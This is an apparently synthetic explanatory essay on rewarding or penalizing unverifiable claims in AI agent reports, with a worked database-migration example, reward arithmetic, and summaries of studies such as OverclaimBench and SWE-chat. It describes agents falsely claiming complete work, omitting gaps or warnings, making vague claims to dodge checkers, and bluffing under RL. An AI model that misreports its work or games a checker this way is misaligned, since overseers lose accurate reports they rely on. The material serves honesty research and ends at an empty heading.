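# Penalizing unverifiable claims in AI agent reports, and what it costs honest uncertainty

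## What can a checker confirm in an AI agent's report?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and call other programs, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. When it stops, it writes an agent report, which describes what it did, what it found and what it left undone. Often people read only this report. Developers use it to decide whether to accept a change, and an agent that resumes the job later may have little other information. For that reason, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that evaluators should score the report separately from the task.

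Agents' reports are sometimes false. One way to train agents to make fewer false statements is to compare each statement with logs, files and system state, and take reward away when the evidence refutes it. An agent can avoid this penalty by making statements that nobody can check, so a stricter rule would penalize those too. But honest warnings can also be impossible to check, and the stricter rule would penalize them as well. How much harm the stricter rule does therefore depends on which statements a checker can confirm or refute, and why it can't do so for the rest.

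### How a reward reaches the report

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader takes the agent's report into account, training also shapes how the model writes reports, even if no one intended it.

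In training, an agent's whole attempt often gets a single score at the end. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that because the individual steps aren't scored, training can reinforce a false closing sentence along with the sound work before it. They add that a single score does not in itself favor false reports, but it does if a report that looks successful earns reward for unfinished work. They cite OpenAI's account of its o3 model, in which OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

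The evidence a grader sees also matters. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes how a logged summary can differ from what actually ran. If the reward is computed from that summary, the agent gets credit for work it did not do. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when reinforcement learning teaches a model to make claims it cannot support, even with rewards that a program can verify. Its experiments use small open-weight models on artificial exercises, programming and school arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the findings extend to larger models and open-ended tasks.

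Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require any grader to make a mistake. The work may have taken so little effort during training that the model always did what it reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing a task from reporting it as finished, and the difference would show only later, on tasks that take more effort to finish. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The paper tests neither explanation, but which one is right affects how well a penalty for false claims would work. If goal misgeneralization is the cause, the original training contained no false claims to penalize, so adding a penalty would change little until the training tasks became long or tedious enough that some attempts fell short.

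### From a report to three verdicts

A checker is the program or model that compares a report with the evidence. It must first split the report into claims, because a paragraph can be partly true and partly false. For example, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and then audited them. They instructed a model to split each article into claims that each state one fact, name their subject so that they can stand alone, and are something a reference work could confirm. The model was to list at most ten claims per article and skip opinions, hedged language and vague statements.

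Skipping hedged sentences loses little in an encyclopedia, but some of the most useful sentences in an agent's report are hedged. A checker told to skip them would give no verdict on a line like "the export may fail." Whoever builds a checker for training has to decide whether to exclude such sentences, so that they count for nothing, or judge them like any others.

Claims that stay in get one of three verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence confirms it, contradicted if the evidence refutes it, and unverifiable if the evidence settles it neither way. (Saeed and Razniewski use "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient" for the same division.)

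To illustrate the verdicts, suppose an agent moves an online shop's order database to a new database system. The task covers one project folder and one database. The checker has a log of every command the agent issued, with the printed output, and copies of the project folder from before and after, but no snapshot of the rest of the disk. One command ran a clean-up script that deletes every file matching a name pattern in a directory shared with other programs. The script deleted two files there and printed nothing. This is a side effect, a change the agent caused that the task did not ask for. The agent's report contains six statements.

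| Statement in the report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "All 42 tests pass" | Supported | The log holds the output of a full test run after the last edit, with 42 passes and no failures. |
| "Testing went well" | Unverifiable | No particular test result would prove or disprove "well". |
| "No other service is affected" | Unverifiable | The evidence covers one folder and one database; the sentence covers every program that might depend on them. |
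| "I deleted two index files outside the project folder" | Unverifiable | The log shows the script starting, but no snapshot shows which files were there before. |
| "The nightly export may fail" | Unverifiable | The export has not run yet. |
| "I am not sure the time zones converted correctly" | Unverifiable | The sentence is about the agent's own doubt, and the logs and files hold no measurement of that. |

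Nothing here is contradicted. If the log had shown 41 passes and one failure, the claim about the 42 tests would be.

A "supported" verdict confirms only what a claim literally says. Yang and colleagues found a real database migration that required the same indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches) on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." That was wrong, because the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes whenever a table's key already combined several columns. The narrower claim "Two index tests pass" would have been supported. Evidence can also be out of date. In another of their cases, an agent reported production "deployed and healthy" based on a health result from an older version of the code.

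A mismatch penalty takes reward away when the checker finds a claim contradicted. It would not penalize any of the six statements above, since one is supported and the other five are not contradicted. Suppose instead that the test run ended with 41 passes and one failure. The agent would be penalized for writing "all 42 tests pass". It would not be penalized for writing "41 of 42 tests pass", which is true but may look like failure to whatever else is grading the attempt. It would also avoid the penalty by writing "testing went well", which sounds like success. If any other part of the reward favors the appearance of success, the vague statement earns more than the exact one. Smyth and colleagues think such a preference is plausible, because evaluators may rate a report that discloses partial work below one that claims completion. An unverifiability penalty, which takes reward away when the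 checker can neither confirm nor refute a claim, is meant to discourage the vague statement, but it would also penalize the deletion notice.

### Where unverifiability comes from

The five unverifiable statements are unverifiable for different reasons, and the reasons call for different repairs.

The deletion was a definite event that left a definite trace, but a checker can't confirm the notice because nobody kept that trace. A snapshot of the shared directory would have made the same sentence a supported claim. LLMpedia gives a rough idea of how much thin records alone can raise the share of unverifiable claims. The project started from one article, followed links outward, and checked a sample at each distance against Wikipedia. Two links out, Wikipedia covered 92% of the sampled subjects, and 14.4% of the claims about covered subjects were unverifiable. Six links out, coverage was 51%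 and the unverifiable share was 43.0%. The refuted share hardly changed, from 1.1% to 1.0%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the evidence becomes scarcer while the model's accuracy holds steady. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because an invented detail about an obscure subject would also count as unverifiable.

A single broken service is enough to disprove the claim "No other service is affected", but supporting it would require checking every service that could have broken. Better logging helps only up to a point. The agent can instead make a narrower claim that a log can support, such as "the four services in the deployment file answered a health check after the migration", but the reader then learns nothing about any other service.

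A checker can't confirm a forecast until the evidence exists, but some checkers can defer the claim. In *Gamma* (2026), a system for robots that must remember what they have done, a deferred claim has no effect, and the verifier tests it again at each step until the evidence settles it or the episode ends. This suits a robot whose next camera frame is moments away. It suits training on a database migration less well when the agent warns that the following night's export may fail. The export runs after the attempt ends, so someone would have to keep the environment running and withhold the reward until then. The word "may" is also a problem, because a successful export would not refute the warning, although a failed one would support it.

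The statement "I am not sure the time zones converted correctly" concerns both the conversion and the agent's credence, the probability the agent gives to the conversion having worked. A checker could test the conversion by comparing timestamps in the old database with those in the new one. If every timestamp converted correctly, the agent may still have been right to be unsure, given what it had looked at. A checker that reads the statement as "the time zones converted wrongly" would then mark an honest doubt as contradicted.

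The agent had no such excuse for writing "Testing went well." The evidence was in the log, but the claim is too vague to check against it. The agent could have made it checkable without extra work. Vagueness, hedging and overstatement are not always this easy to tell apart. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and reported that the plugin "should start normally." When the user tried it, it hung. The researchers counted the statement as unfaithful, though they granted that "should" preserved some uncertainty.

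An agent can make its claims easier to check by wording them precisely and sometimes by running another test before it writes the report. It can't supply a snapshot that the developers never set up or an export that won't exist until tomorrow. A single verdict of "unverifiable" doesn't distinguish vagueness the agent could have avoided from gaps in its knowledge that it couldn't fill.

### The same claim, a different checker

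Whether a claim is unverifiable depends on the checker's records as well as on the claim. The deletion notice is unverifiable for a checker without a snapshot and supported for one with it. Two checkers with the same evidence can also reach different verdicts if one requires more proof. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which disagreed with their human annotators about a report that the command `npm install` (which installs a JavaScript project's dependencies) had generated a file called `package-lock.json`. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation then succeeded in the same directory. The annotators accepted the claim because creating the file is a normal effect of that command. FaithDetector flagged it because no later step had confirmed that the file was there. Both positions are defensible, but an agent in training under the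 stricter checker would learn to run a confirming command for everything or to leave such details out.

The choice of evidence source alone can change the share of claims that a checker finds unverifiable. Saeed and Razniewski checked LLMpedia's articles on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia topics twice, once against Wikipedia and once against a curated set of websites. The unverifiable share was 13.3% with Wikipedia and 23.0% with the websites, while the refuted share was 0.8% and 0.7%. In that setting, a penalty on refuted claims would have been about the same with either source, but a penalty on unverifiable claims would have been much larger with the websites.

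Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, found the same dependence in a very small study of software fixes. On a platform where several agents work together, one coordinating agent announces the defects it has repaired. Lei and Lei checked the ten announcements that described a specific change to a specific file. They confirmed six at the stated place. Searching the whole codebase raised the count to eight, because two fixes were in a different file from the one announced. They missed a ninth fix because it was in a file with the right name but in a directory their search had left out. They could not reproduce their verdict that the tenth was missing, since the code was in the directories they had searched. Eight other announcements described the system's behavior, which inspecting source code could not confirm.

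Ten claims from one agent can't establish a rate, and the 95% confidence interval around the 60% runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei also operate the announcing agent and did all the checking themselves. The study is more useful as a record of how a claim can fail a check because of how the checker searched, which doesn't show that the claim is false.

That is why a checker needs to keep "unverifiable" separate from "contradicted". Saeed and Razniewski let their checking model answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim. In their examples, a source that dates a school's founding to 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920, but a source that mentions only the school's location in Paris is insufficient. A source that doesn't mention the Bauhaus is also insufficient to refute the claim that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum.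 The program also scans the model's explanations and changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the verdict rests on a phrase like "does not mention". This changed 2.3% of the initial refutations.

Even so, "refuted" remained the least reliable verdict. A human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones and 81.8% of the "refuted" ones. The annotator judged 24 claims to be refuted, while the model judged 33. The sample and the judging model were both small, and the claims were about encyclopedia topics. But if a checker for agent reports erred in the same direction, a mismatch penalty would punish some agents for true statements that the records don't mention.

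For agent reports, the rule also needs an exception, because missing evidence refutes a claim when the record is complete. If the log contains every command the agent issued and no test command is among them, the log contradicts "I ran the tests", and it would be odd to call that claim unverifiable. The designer of a checker has to know what each record covers completely. The migration log contains every command the agent issued, but not everything a script did after a command started it.

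### How often reports go wrong

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, on this kind of complete record. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs: planning a software team's next sprint from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files fit within each model's context window, so no model had to skip any for lack of space. The transcripts show which file contents reached the agent, and the test was lenient, since a file counted as touched if even one line unique to it appeared. Agents ran in the same command-line tools that real users have. The prompts did not tell them to cheat, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

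In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, either because the agent explicitly claimed a complete review (52.8% of incomplete runs) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The misleading share ranged by model from 59.0% (Claude Opus 5) to 96.2% (GPT-5.6-luna).

A mismatch penalty would catch an explicit false claim of a full review, because the transcript contradicts it. It would miss a gap that the report doesn't mention, because there is no claim to score. Grok-4.6 is the extreme case. It falsely claimed a full review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 54 others, so under a mismatch penalty alone, it would rank among the more honest models in the set.

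The false claims also hid real failures. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a partial review missed even more (76.8%), but they had told readers not to rely on it.

These rates may not apply to other work. There were only five jobs, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the jobs mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

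Yang and colleagues instead studied ordinary use. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects whose developers opted in to logging. They compared the claims in each report with the preceding record and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

The label "unfaithful" covers more than contradicted claims. The annotators used it when the record held evidence against a claim, and also when a claim identifiably went beyond what the record established, as with the plugin that "should start normally." Some of the 37.24% would therefore count as unverifiable under the three verdicts, and a mismatch penalty would not apply to those claims. The figure also excludes claims that the annotators could not resolve, so the true share of reports with a false statement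 could be higher or lower.

To study the kinds of error, the researchers used a different set of 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of the claims they could classify, the agent reported completed work or working behavior that the record did not support, often alongside real edits and passing tests. For 56 of the 395, about one in seven, the researchers could not establish the precise problem because the records did not show the relevant state of the work. This is not an estimate of how many agent claims are unverifiable in general, but it shows that an outsider with the log may be unable to tell exactly what was wrong even after the agent has admitted an error.

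FaithDetector, the checker from the same study, shows how well an automated tool can judge claims that records settle. It runs on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and follows the study's list of error types. Tested on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. FaithDetector's scores are good, perhaps good enough to use it as a training signal, though Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. But the test left out every claim that the annotators had marked as unresolved, so it didn't measure how FaithDetector handles a claim about a deletion that no snapshot recorded.

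None of these studies estimates how many of an agent's accurate statements about side effects, risks and doubts a checker would mark as unverifiable. OverclaimBench scores statements about which files an agent covered, which can be checked against the transcript. The SWE-chat study counts unfaithful claims and sets aside the unresolved ones. LLMpedia's splitting step discards hedged sentences before the checker sees them. Anyone considering a penalty for all unverifiable claims would want the missing estimate first. Experimenters could get it by planting side effects and risks they know to be real, collecting the reports in which agents mention them, and counting how many of those mentions a checker with ordinary logs can confirm.

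## What problem does a penalty on unverifiable claims solve?

An unverifiability penalty applies to sentences like "testing went well" in the migration report, which a mismatch penalty leaves unpenalized. Whether it is large enough to deter such sentences depends on what else the agent could have written, and some notation makes that comparison exact.

Suppose a checker adds s to the agent's reward for each supported claim, and subtracts c for each contradicted claim and u for each unverifiable one. If the agent writes nothing, the reward doesn't change. With only a mismatch penalty, s and u are both zero. Now set s = c = 1, and suppose one of 42 tests failed.

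| What the agent writes | Verdict | Reward if u = 0 | Reward if u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All 42 tests pass" | Contradicted | −1 | −1 |
| "Testing went well" | Unverifiable | 0 | −0.2 |
| Nothing about the tests | None | 0 | 0 |
| "41 of 42 tests pass" | Supported | +1 | +1 |

With no penalty on unverifiable claims (u = 0), the agent scores a full point higher by replacing the false claim with the vague one, and the vague claim scores no worse than silence. With u = 0.2, the vague claim scores lower than both silence and the admission.

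The admission earns the most in both columns, but u can still matter if the checker doesn't supply the whole reward or the agent doesn't try every option. Suppose another grader favors reports that sound successful and adds 0.1 for "testing went well". The vague claim then scores 0.1 more than silence with u = 0 and 0.1 less with u = 0.2. The problem is bigger if the designer sets s to zero, because the admission then earns nothing. Without u, even a tiny bonus for sounding successful then gives the vague claim the highest reward. Training can also strengthen only what the model already writes. If none of its sampled attempts contains the admission, the +1 has no effect, and the vague claim is compared only with the false claim and silence.

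Raising c, the mismatch penalty, doesn't solve this. It makes the false claim less attractive, but the vague claim still carries no penalty, so the agent has more reason to be vague. An agent could also admit one failed test and hide the admission among ten favorable sentences that nobody can check. The agent loses no points for those sentences when u = 0, but when u = 0.2 it loses 2 points, twice what the admission earned.

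Perhaps the best argument for the penalty is that an agent can often avoid it by doing something useful. Suppose the agent hasn't run the tests and thinks the probability that they all pass is 0.4. Writing "all 42 tests pass" would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so with u = 0 the agent does better with a vague report, which scores 0. But it could run the tests and report the result, which scores +1 whatever the result is. Setting u to 0.2 increases the advantage of checking over being vague from 1 point to 1.2.

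### Factuality training already has such a penalty

Researchers who train language models to write accurate long answers already penalize unverifiable claims through the way they measure accuracy. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, introduced VeriScore, a metric that extracts claims from an answer, searches for evidence on each one and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used VeriScore to compare models they had trained in different ways. They list its labels as supported, contradicted and inconclusive, and VeriScore's guidelines count the last two as unsupported.

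VeriScore calculates an answer's precision by dividing the number of supported claims by the number of extracted claims. Inconclusive and contradicted claims both count only in the denominator, so in the notation above, VeriScore sets u equal to c. The metric is still used in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), whose main measure combines it with a score for how many supported claims the answer contains.

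A metric becomes a penalty once someone trains on it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did so with this reward for a well-formed answer:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of extracted claims, and λ and μ are weights that the researchers choose. The log term rewards detail, because precision alone would favor very short answers.

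If 8 of an answer's 9 claims are supported, its precision term is 8/10 = 0.80. Adding an inconclusive claim lowers the term to 8/11, or about 0.73, and so does adding a contradicted one. Adding a supported claim instead raises it to 9/11, or about 0.82, and raises the detail term too. So the model loses reward for a true statement if the search finds no evidence for it.

This implicit u shrinks as the answer grows. If 40 of 45 claims are supported, an extra inconclusive claim lowers the precision term from 0.87 to 0.85, a loss of about 0.02 instead of 0.07. An agent under such a reward could reduce the penalty on its vague sentences by surrounding them with trivial facts supported by the log. Something similar happened in an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were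 not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but hardly addressed the question. The third term of the reward is meant to discourage such answers.

By the researchers' own measures, training with the full reward cut the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and raised the number of supported claims by 23%, averaged over six benchmarks. A judging model also preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time. Training with a penalty on inconclusive claims can therefore produce more accurate and more detailed answers, but these results don't show how much the penalty contributed, because the reward penalized contradicted claims equally and included two other terms.

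The penalty doesn't apply to every statement. Song and colleagues criticized earlier metrics for assuming that every claim is verifiable, so VeriScore first extracts only the claims it classifies as verifiable. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version of the metric, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, includes the details needed to identify it, and should be checkable against reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. A sentence that doesn't fit this definition is left out of T and, like silence, isn't penalized.

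Discarding statements that don't look checkable makes sense for a metric, since nobody needs to fact-check a greeting. In a reward, it unintentionally exempts those statements from the penalty. "I am not sure the time zones converted correctly" would probably be exempt, which is good for honest doubt, but so would "Testing went well", the kind of sentence that motivates the penalty. The reward would then mainly penalize statements specific enough to look checkable, such as "I deleted two index files outside the project folder", when the evidence is missing. Anyone who uses this reward in agent training should therefore check what the extraction step discards before concluding that the model has stopped being evasive.

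### A reward that punishes only contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward that doesn't penalize unverifiable claims (u = 0). Their binary retrieval-augmented reward compares a whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 1 if the judging model finds no contradiction, or 0 if it finds even one. The instructions to the judging model explicitly give 1 to an answer containing information that is absent from the documents but doesn't conflict with them. An answer of "I don't know" also earns 1. One passage in the paper uses a stricter standard than the reward does, defining a correct answer as one whose every statement is supported by the evidence, which would make missing support an error.

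The researchers compared this reward with VeriScore on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. For long answers, the error rate in the table is the share of extracted claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. For short answers, it is the share of wrong answers when the model may say "I don't know". The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a language model to compare answers to open-ended instructions.

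| Model | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Trained on VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Trained on the binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The reward without an unverifiability penalty did better on every measure in the table, which suggests that accuracy doesn't require one. It also reduced the claims that it didn't penalize directly. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped claims that the evidence didn't support.

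But the two rewards differ in more than u, since one scores claims separately and the other judges the whole answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a variant of VeriScore that penalized only contradicted claims, which comes closer to changing u alone. The model exploited it by making correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Quality also fell when they turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a pass mark of 0.5. The researchers credit the combination of a whole-answer judgment and a binary score, and their ablations fit that explanation better than the idea that leaving unverifiable claims unpenalized helped.

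The evidence was also unusually plentiful, since the researchers discarded any training question for which they had found fewer than three documents. If the web covers a subject well, some page will often contradict an invented date or job title, so a penalty on contradictions catches much of what the model makes up. But an agent's log may contain nothing that contradicts an invented claim about a program outside the project folder. The binary reward succeeded where an unverifiability penalty is least needed, so its success is weak evidence that it would work for agents with sparse records.

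Counting every inconclusive claim as an error did not by itself keep the VeriScore-trained model specific. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that it tended to write high-level, trivially true statements where the model trained on the binary reward gave details. The VeriScore-trained model's AlpacaEval score also fell by 12.5 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report no such loss of helpfulness from training on their three-part reward, so this vagueness is probably avoidable.

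### When the uncheckable answer pays better

*Honesty Is a Race* tests more directly what happens when a reward favors a statement that nobody can check. In its programming exercise, a model sees a specification and a short Python function and decides whether the function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, which a checker can test by running the function on that input. Or it can answer "correct", which no test can confirm, because a function that passes some tests may still fail others.

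The model gets a reward of b for answering "correct", whether or not that is true, r for a counterexample that works, and nothing for one that fails. On a buggy program, it can therefore always get b by falsely answering "correct". If it attempts a counterexample instead, its average reward is pr, where p is the fraction of its attempts that pass the check. The researchers predicted that honest answers would persist through training if pr/b is greater than 1.

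The prediction follows from the training method, GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. In a group of n answers, where k are bluffs and the rest are attempts, a bluff's expected reward minus the average is (n − k)/n × (b − pr), and an attempt's is k/n × (pr − b). The mix of answers changes how strongly training favors one kind over the other, but which kind it favors depends only on whether b or pr is larger.

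Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language in which rules derive new facts from given ones. The model had to decide whether a goal followed from the facts. It could prove that the goal followed, or list everything that did follow to show that the goal wasn't there. The answer "derivable" without a valid proof received a reward of 0.6, so that it would serve the same role as "correct" in the programming exercise. Honesty was the share of underivable goals that the model called underivable.

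On the easier Datalog exercise, the model was 99% honest before this training. With pr/b at 0.80, honesty fell to 1% or 2% within 40 steps and then to zero. With pr/b at 1.07, two runs ended at 94% and 96% honesty. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, defined as honesty of 20% or less. In six of the seven, the researchers could bracket the threshold between a ratio at which honesty collapsed and one at which it didn't. Four of these brackets contained 1, and two lay slightly below it.

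Training had changed the collapsed models' reports far more than their internal representations, which still distinguished the two kinds of goal. Before training, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On ten collapsed models, the same probe still scored a random derivable goal above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

To find out why honesty survived in some runs that started with pr/b below 1, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave honest answers the reward r at random, whether or not their evidence was valid. Its probability of doing so equaled the model's initial success rate, so the expected reward was the same under both systems at the start. At pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell in all four checker runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while it collapsed in all four lottery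 runs. Training with the checker had made the model better at producing valid evidence, raising p from 0.77 to about 0.87 and pr/b above 1. The lottery did not reward this improvement. The "race" in the title is between the model getting better at honest attempts and bluffs crowding them out.

The same arithmetic applies to the reward for agent reports. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing. Add c to each one, and a contradicted claim pays 0, an unverifiable claim pays c − u and a supported claim pays s + c. So b = c − u and r = s + c, and an agent that must choose between a checkable claim and a vague one will learn to make the checkable claim if

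p(s + c) > c − u.

Here p is the probability that the checkable claim earns a "supported" verdict, and failed attempts count as contradicted. Under a mismatch penalty alone, s and u are zero and the condition becomes p > 1, which is impossible, so any risk of contradiction makes the vague claim the better choice. This is the strongest theoretical case for going beyond a mismatch penalty. With s = c = 1, raising u from 0 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for p from 0.5 to 0.4, so the penalty on unverifiable claims matters most for work where good evidence is hard to produce.

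On this scale, silence scores c whatever the value of u, so a penalty on unverifiable claims can make an agent prefer silence to vagueness but can't make it prefer a risky checkable claim to silence. Only a reward for supported claims can do that, unless the developers require the report to cover the point.

Setting b to zero corresponds to u = c, which is how VeriScore treats inconclusive claims. *Honesty Is a Race* includes Datalog runs of this kind, which gave a reward of 1 for either answer with valid evidence and nothing otherwise. The models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout. This training also prepared them for a less favorable reward. On the harder Datalog exercise, it raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then set r so low that pr/b would have been 0.92 for the original model. Three runs from the improved model never fell below 67% honesty, while three runs from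 the original model at the same payoff fell to between 4% and 15%. The researchers recommend rewarding verified evidence generously at first, then lowering that reward once the model's success rate is high enough to keep it honest.

Another experiment trained a small model on grade-school math problems, with "I don't know" as the safe answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when λ = p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy when it answers. That accuracy was 70.1%, so the threshold was about 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% and 3% of problems in two runs. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A run at 1.25 times the threshold kept answering 94% of problems because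 the model's accuracy improved quickly enough to make answering worthwhile.

In agent reports, λ has the same role as c. A mismatch penalty that is too harsh can make a model give the safe answer even when it has a better one. A penalty of 0.2 for "I don't know" would raise the predicted threshold from 2.34 to about 3.0, which would let the designer use a harsher mismatch penalty. It would also penalize the model when "I don't know" is the accurate answer.

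### How the penalty can be too large

If pr/b were all that mattered, a designer could maximize it by giving very little reward for any unverifiable claim. This goes wrong in the programming exercise because "Correct" is a bluff when the program is buggy but the right answer when it is correct, and training on one kind of program also changes how the model answers on the other.

This spillover causes trouble in both directions. Early in training, learning from correct programs makes the model more likely to answer "correct" on buggy programs too. The researchers represent this effect with a term κ. Honesty rises from the start only if pr/b exceeds 1 + κ, where p is weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both answers. κ shrinks as the model's answers on correct programs settle, which explains why a 3-billion-parameter coding model at pr/b = 1.25 went from recognizing 66% of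 buggy programs to none, then recovered to 39% by step 100.

At high ratios, the push toward "buggy" also makes the models more likely to call correct programs buggy. From measurements before training, the researchers predicted that this effect would outweigh the opposite push from the correct programs above about pr/b = 2.2. They tested two code models at ratios of 2 and 3. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, close to their starting rates of 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 3, those rates were only 45% and 52%. The models then recognized 93% and 87% of buggy programs, partly because they were calling so many programs buggy.

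This is a warning for defenders of an unverifiability penalty, because raising u raises the ratio. With s = c = 1, pr/b equals 2p/(1 − u). For the coding model, whose p was 0.735, the ratio would be 1.47 without the penalty and 1.84 with u = 0.2. It would reach the ceiling when u is about one third, and 3 when u is about one half. These figures come from translating a small experiment into a different reward, so they aren't suitable as settings for a real agent. But they suggest that the harmful range may begin well before an unverifiable claim is penalized as heavily as a contradicted one.

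The answer the models lost above the ceiling was true, but no test could confirm it. An agent is in the same position when it reports a real deletion but has no snapshot to prove it. In one run, the researchers removed the correct programs from training, so the model was never rewarded for calling a correct program correct. By step 30, it recognized every buggy program, but the share of correct programs it called correct had fallen from 80% to zero.

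High ratios had little effect on the Datalog models. On the easier exercise, they still recognized 98% of derivable goals at a ratio of 3, against 100% at 1.07. A true "derivable" in that exercise could earn a full point with a proof, whereas the models had no way to prove a true "correct" in the programming exercise. The contrast suggests that a penalty does less damage to true statements when the agent can prove them. This fits the researchers' account of the ceiling, though each programming result comes from a single run.

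## Why would such a penalty silence true warnings and doubts?

An agent that has noticed a problem can mention it or leave it out, and leaving it out scores zero. To compare the two options, let p now stand for the agent's credence in a claim, and q for the chance that the checker settles the claim by finding it supported or contradicted. As before, s is the reward for a supported claim, and c and u are the penalties for contradicted and unverifiable ones. If settled verdicts are always correct, making the claim earns on average

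q[ps − (1 − p)c] − (1 − q)u.

This is above zero only if

p > c/(s + c) + (1 − q)u/(q(s + c)).

The first term is the bar for a claim that the checker is certain to settle. The unverifiability penalty adds the second term, which grows without limit as q falls. With s = c = 1, the agent needs at least the following credence before speaking beats silence:

| Chance of a settled verdict (q) | u = 0 | u = 0.02 | u = 0.2 |
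|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | Never pays |
| 0 | Makes no difference | Never pays | Never pays |

With u = 0.2, the bar reaches 1 at q = 1/6. When q is lower than that, the agent loses reward on average even when it states something it knows for certain. The general cut-off is q = u/(s + u), so setting s to zero makes silence at least as good as any claim.

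Real checkers also make mistakes, which may hurt honest reporters more than dishonest ones. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), language models used a verified record to judge whether a source was reporting honestly. Three large models reliably lowered their trust when a check failed, but did not reliably raise it when a check passed. Irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest", changed their answers. The test covered only 64 simulated worlds, and the models answered in one token, so models that reason first might do better. If a checker marks a tenth of the true claims it settles as contradicted, every bar in the table rises by a factor of 1/0.9. At q = 0.2 and u = 0.2, the bar rises from 0.90 to 1.

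An agent can avoid the penalty by leaving out a warning or doubt, because the checker scores only what the agent writes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar incentive in models that report which factors influenced an answer. A simulated rational agent left out real factors when the amount of auditing depended on its report, but reported truthfully when the auditor also applied a minimum level of auditing regardless of the report. Five language models shifted in the predicted direction, though the paper treats those results as only directional. A checker of agent reports could likewise search for side effects that the report doesn't mention. But it would need records that reveal them, and good records would also have made an honest report of those side effects verifiable.

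The formula shows which tactics raise the score, but agents may or may not discover them in training. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) describes a way to test whether agents that don't use such a tactic failed to discover it or are unable to use it. The test compares agents given an ordinary prompt with agents told that their score is an average over claims and instructed to make fewer. If only the instructed agents make fewer claims, the others could have done so but didn't find the tactic. Omitting a warning takes no skill, so inability is unlikely to protect honest reports for long.

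### The migration report under the penalty

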